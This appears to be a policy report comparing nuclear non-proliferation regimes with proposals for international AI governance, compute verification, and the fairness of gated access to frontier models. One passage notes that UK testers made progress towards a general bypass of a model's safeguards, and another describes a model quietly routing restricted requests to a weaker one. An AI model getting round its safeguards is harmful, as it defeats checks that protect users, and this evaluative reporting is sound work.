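North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. By 1992, the IAEA's analysis suggested that it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal and claimed that it had already served nearly all of the three months' notice during an earlier withdrawal that it had suspended, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council the following month. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty does not require a country that leaves to give up what it built as a member.

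Iran has stayed in the treaty, but inspectors can no longer check much of its programme. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach in June 2025 for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not accounted for its enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. It says the strikes have made safe access impossible.

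On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the council is unlikely to act because either can veto its decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026) reports that in November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had detected the breach, but enforcement depended on governments that disagreed about what to do.

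India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. From 1978 the United States required countries other than the recognised weapon states to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities before it would export nuclear technology to them. The group adopted the same condition in 1992.

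The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines barred most nuclear exports to India unless it opened all its nuclear facilities, including those in its weapons programme, to inspectors. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and the group's guidelines to allow this trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) warned that the changes could damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The group exempted India in September 2008.

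In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Inspectors gained access to reactors that had been closed to them, which is the best argument for the deal. But India kept its weapons and eight uninspected reactors, and could import fuel for power stations while saving its own uranium for bombs. Countries that had renounced weapons to get the same trade had reason to feel cheated. A group of AI suppliers could face similar pressure if an important ally or a large customer refused its terms.

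### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to write minimum safety standards into its law and show that its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

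In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, the national regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

1. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ operations. It would describe the training data and hardware in advance, and the model would undergo a risk evaluation.
2. A company that trained such models would need one for itself, which would depend on its security and past compliance.
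3. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one to operate. It could not serve unlicensed developers, and would have to account for every such chip it bought.

The first threshold would now cover many developers, because a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier for American reporting rules. Like Egan and Heim, Trager and colleagues expected regulators to keep adjusting the threshold.

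Countries often fail to punish treaty violations because each would rather leave the cost to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making restrictions on trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification. Every member would then already have a law against such trade, and would have to take action to avoid enforcing it. But if one large market left, others might follow.

The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell from a car whether its designers used an unlicensed model. Certification could also reward countries for good laws more than for good practice. The scheme is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, whose tighter standards brought no clear improvement in the shell-company experiments. Trager and colleagues would assess results as well as laws, so a lot would depend on how the new organisation measured results.

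The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies. This makes agreement easier, but a certified country could hold its companies to strict rules while its army trained a more dangerous model.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe lead a group with three commitments. Members would regulate AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from obtaining dangerous ones. The proposal is based on the lead countries' control of the chip supply. They contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips.

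| | Nuclear treaty | International AI Organization | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Countries that export nuclear technology | Certified countries, through their trade laws | The United States and its allies |
| What they grant | Reactors, fuel and knowledge | Markets for AI products, and chips and other inputs | Chips, cloud computing, models and a share of the economic benefits |
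| What the applicant promises | To renounce weapons and accept safeguards | To license developers and data centres, and possibly to restrict trade with outsiders | To regulate catastrophic risks and help restrict exports |
| Who inspects | The IAEA | The organisation checks countries, and national regulators check companies | The group's experts and other members, backed by national intelligence agencies |
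| Penalty | A report to the Security Council, and possible loss of supplies | Loss of certification | Expulsion, and loss of chips and software |

The benefits could include cheap access to models, computing power reserved for running them, training for local experts, or cash. O'Keefe thinks they must be generous, partly because China offers technology with fewer conditions. But a country that received chips or model weights could leave the group and keep them, much as North Korea kept its nuclear programme. Hosted access avoids this problem. Chips partly avoid it because they soon fall behind newer ones, whereas plutonium stays usable in weapons for decades.

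A country gains from joining only if the value of access (A) minus the cost of the obligations (C) is greater than what it could get without joining (B). Suppose, for illustration, that access is worth $10 billion a year and the obligations cost $1 billion. If open-weight models and rival suppliers provide $6 billion of value, the country gains $3 billion by joining. If they provide $9.5 billion, it does better outside. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so B is probably higher than when O'Keefe wrote.

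O'Keefe concedes that the plan would be much weaker if China built its own advanced chip industry and stayed out of the plan. The plan also works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that regards its leading AI company as a military asset may regulate it leniently.

### Could inspectors check promises about AI?

Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country had, where they were and what they had computed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for finding this out. One of its authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, but the paper acknowledges that some of the methods are not ready, especially those that change the hardware.

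| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips | Manufacturers could record new chips now, but there is no international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and connected as described | Feasible for declared sites, but no treaty gives inspectors a right of entry |
| Training records | What the chips computed | A research design that needs chips with trustworthy logs |
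| Devices built into chips | Where a chip is, or how much computing its owner may do | Location checks are closest to use; usage limits need more development |

Chip counts show only how much computing a country could do. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention rules that would trigger scrutiny of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or of any training run above 10²⁵ operations. A cluster at the first limit, working at 40% of its capacity, would reach the second in less than three days. An inspector who counted its chips once a year would not know whether it had been used for such a run.

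Training records could fill this gap. Trager and colleagues rely on a design from computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In it, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the recorded run would have produced them. If a fingerprint matches no declared run, the chip was used for a hidden one.

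The sample can be small. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and uses 2,000 of them for a secret run, and each of those saves a fingerprint. Inspectors who examine 150 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If only a tenth of the 2,000 chips save a fingerprint during the run, inspectors need to examine about 1,500. Sampling registered chips would not reveal a run on unregistered ones, such as smuggled chips, so Shavit's scheme also requires monitoring of the chip supply.

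Devices in the chips could prevent a violation instead of detecting it later. With an offline licence, for example, a chip stops working after a permitted amount of computing until its owner gets a new code from the regulator. The device has to withstand tampering by a government with skilled engineers and physical possession of the chip. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how robust these devices could be against such opponents.

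Computing power is in some ways easier to track than nuclear material. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without the measurement error they face at a plutonium plant. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide.

But chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so inspectors would have to examine much more ordinary business. Evidence of training can also disappear quickly. The uranium traces that the IAEA questioned in Iran came largely from activities more than 20 years earlier, whereas a developer can delete the records of a training run in minutes unless the chips keep a protected log. A trained model is also easier to move than uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive,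 and anyone who copies it can skip the training that inspectors are watching for.

### The Manchester Compact

The latest attempt at an international agreement began on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Britain wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

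The announcement offers no chips, models or market access in return for compliance, and sets no penalty for refusing. Burnham offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute without stating any conditions. The institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and inspectors could check compliance against them. To turn the compact into a trade, Britain would need the support of countries that control more of the supply of chips and models, above all the United States.

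## Who is shut out, and who decides?

Conditions on access give power to whoever sets them. For the strongest AI models, that means a few American companies and, since June 2026, the US government. Critics object that they decide who gets protection first and who can compete, while the people affected have little say. Anyone refused access has few alternatives, because only a handful of companies have a frontier model to offer.

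The companies also use the capability themselves before anyone else can apply for access. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026, staff at leading AI companies were using unreleased models about two months ahead of the public ones. The institute wants the government to have early access to those models too. That would give officials a check on the companies, but no one else would get early access.

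### Choosing the first partners

Large American firms dominated the early partner lists. Project Glasswing's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and OpenAI's first named members were mostly big banks and technology companies. In May, health system leaders were still hoping to join Glasswing, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Starting with big suppliers has a practical advantage. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits without using the model. But this approach doesn't help with software that a hospital wrote itself, or with an old scanner whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

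The US government then took a role in the selection through its executive order of 2 June, which lets developers work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, as A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out. The law firm suggests that infrastructure companies engage with the responsible agencies early to position themselves for selection. A rural water company probably can't do that as easily as a large bank with a Washington office.

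How much control the government has is disputed. In July 2026, CNBC cited anonymous sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reporting that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. A White House official replied that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's decision in June to clear named partners for Mythos 5. OpenAI's public statement on GPT-5.6 was more ambiguous. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government.

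By September, membership was "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) warns that secrecy leaves room for speculation about cronyism. None of this is evidence of favouritism, but without published criteria an honest official has no good way to rebut the charge.

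### Smaller defenders wait longer

The complaint about unequal protection is that organisations with the weakest defences get the tools last. Glasswing's confidentiality agreements made this worse at first by limiting what members could tell outsiders about the threats they found. For example, a bank that discovered a weakness in widely used software could not freely warn a hospital that used it too.

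Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the Cloud Security Act, asked Anthropic to reconsider. On 18 May, about six weeks after the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that members could now share their findings outside the programme. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Anthropic had told the newspaper the partners asked for confidentiality at the outset. Some secrecy is sensible because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers as well as defenders, but a member could have warned another organisation privately, so the original terms were probably broader than security required.

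The June order directs officials to help smaller defenders (rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities) get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Whether this shortens their wait depends on who decides what is appropriate, and on whether a hospital with two IT staff has time to use the tools.

### Advantages for incumbents

A separate complaint is that the conditions commercially benefit the companies that set them and the large firms that meet them. Anthropic's treatment of AI researchers in June is the clearest example.

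When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a weaker model answered some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in Fable 5's 319-page system card but did not tell users when it happened, so a researcher building an AI system could get the weaker model's answer without knowing it, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow the development of self-improving AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everyone else have it.

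Anthropic changed course the next day. It said it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers who reach the model through their own software a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the risk of helping foreign adversaries improve their chips.

A hidden limit may make safeguards harder for an attacker to study. But an honest user who is unaware of it may mistake a weak answer for the model's best, or publish an inaccurate comparison of models. People also can't contest a restriction they can't see. The visible version removes those problems, although Anthropic still decides which research counts as competition.

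Anthropic has a similar advantage in biology. In June its scientists were using the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up parts of protein design about tenfold, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Outside biologists were still waiting for a programme through which they could apply for access. Some head start is unavoidable because a company has to test its own model, but drug design is also a business in which Anthropic's customers compete.

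The government's testing framework raises the same concern about rule-making. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration said it was talking to many more companies, but smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

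The immediate disadvantage may be modest, since the framework covers only the most advanced closed models and most small developers don't have such a model. The disadvantage is greater for a company that is about to build one and cannot find out what the government will expect. No source has measured how many customers or sales the excluded firms have lost, so there is more evidence of unequal treatment than of its commercial effect.

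### Exclusion by nationality

Some applicants cannot qualify because of the country they are in, whatever they prove about themselves. The 12 June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models was the broadest case, but it lasted only 18 days. Exclusion through partner lists has been narrower but has lasted longer.

Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to "a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the government to add foreign partners as quickly as possible. The restriction covered biology as well as cybersecurity, because Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives access to the same model. A vaccine institute in Oxford therefore had to wait, however good its biosafety record. This was a step back from Glasswing's expansion in June, which included organisations in more than 15 countries.

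Britain's AI Security Institute was also left out. Jones (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model. American organisations did get access, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared only the US government would review frontier models.

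Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Kelly's summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration also wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

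If the policy covered every new model, it may also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision. But the British institute had tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, so either the companies applied the policy differently or American testers had finished with Astra first. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

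The American argument for going first has some merit, because each extra tester adds another place where a model or its weaknesses could leak. But the institute had a stronger case for access than an ordinary applicant, because its testers had made progress in June towards a general bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Excluding it removed a check that also protected American users and left Britain dependent on another government's assurances.

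### Loss of privacy

People who qualify still have to give up some personal information to get access. Together, identity checks and stored requests can link a named person to the exact questions they asked about weapons, diseases or a client's network. A security researcher who works under a pseudonym for fear of retaliation may not want to create such a record.

Stored identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent the photographs to prove their age. AI companies also use outside suppliers to check identities.

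Businesses face costs before any leak occurs. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026), Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 may require a legal, compliance or procurement review. Unlike a bank, an eight-person testing firm has no departments for this, so it has to pay a lawyer or take the risk.

### Would open access be fairer?

Defenders of conditional access reply that open access also distributes harm unequally, since the organisations least able to use a new model are often the easiest to attack with it. Suppose a bank needs one month to repair the flaws a model can find, and a hospital needs six. The table shows how long each stays exposed after attackers get the model, depending on who had access four months before the attackers did.

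| Who gets the four-month head start | Bank exposed for | Hospital exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 month | 6 months |
| The bank | 0 months | 6 months |
| Both | 0 months | 2 months |

Giving only the bank a head start widens the gap between the bank and the hospital, but on these assumptions the hospital is no worse off than under open access. It could become worse off if attackers who can no longer rob the bank turn to the hospital instead. The hospital gains most from having early access itself, so the complaint about unequal protection is a better argument for widening membership than for abolishing the conditions. However, widening membership also increases the risk of leaks, because every new member is another possible source.

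The programmes have widened. Individuals can now apply for the lower tiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and small testing firms can qualify for the middle tier, though the strongest tools are still reserved for organisations. This answers part of the complaint about incumbents, but it came months after the large firms had started.

People without approval can also use other models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in general performance, according to CNBC. People of any nationality can download it, and the White House framework does not cover it. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In cybersecurity, though, open models still trail the best closed ones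 by several months.

This reply helps the grantors less than it seems to, because better ungated alternatives reduce both what an applicant loses from a refusal and how much the refusal protects anyone. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, favours expanding access through those models to encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

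Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University would put the effort into defences instead. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* starts from the dual-use problem. A model asked for a persuasive email, for example, lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing. They therefore want the main protections placed where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and browsers. They also argue that society becomes more fragile when powerful models are confined to a few companies, because it then depends heavily on those companies' safeguards.

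Glasswing's record supports their emphasis. Open-source maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reported, so paying for more repairs would probably have protected more people than stricter vetting. But early access for defenders also strengthens defences, and it works only if attackers have to wait. The case for restriction is stronger in biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone than a software update.

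### Making the decisions fairer

Grantors could answer much of the criticism by changing how they decide, while keeping their conditions. Existing schemes do little of this beyond publishing their criteria.

| Safeguard | Offered now? | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | By the companies, not the government | Anthropic and OpenAI publish entry conditions; the June order has none for trusted partners |
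| Reasons for refusal | Rarely | Fable 5 gives reasons for some blocked requests; OpenAI gives rejected individuals none |
| Appeal | Not at OpenAI's support desk | Its staff cannot overturn the result of an individual's check |
| Outside audit | Not of admissions | Outsiders test the models, but no programme has published its error rates |
| Expiry dates | For one stage | The order limits the government's early look to 30 days; Anthropic set no date for admitting foreign partners to Mythos 5.1 |

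Published criteria would do the most to reduce favouritism. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to base its criteria for trusted partners on function. A small water company could then qualify because of the service it provides, without needing contacts in Washington. Such criteria could also admit a foreign hospital or testing institute, if the government allowed it.

Giving full reasons for every refusal would help impostors, but a company could still say whether the problem was a missing document, an ineligible purpose or a security concern, and fully explain only the first two. Someone other than the original reviewer could hear appeals and see the confidential evidence that the applicant can't. An auditor could sample refusals to estimate error rates and check whether small or foreign applicants are refused more often than their evidence justifies. To protect privacy,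 the auditor would also have to check that the company deletes identity documents and stored requests when it promised to.

If a restriction expired after, say, six months, the grantor would have to justify renewing it, rather than excluded applicants having to prove that it should end. If an open-weight model had matched the restricted one by then, the grantor would have to explain what the restriction still prevented.
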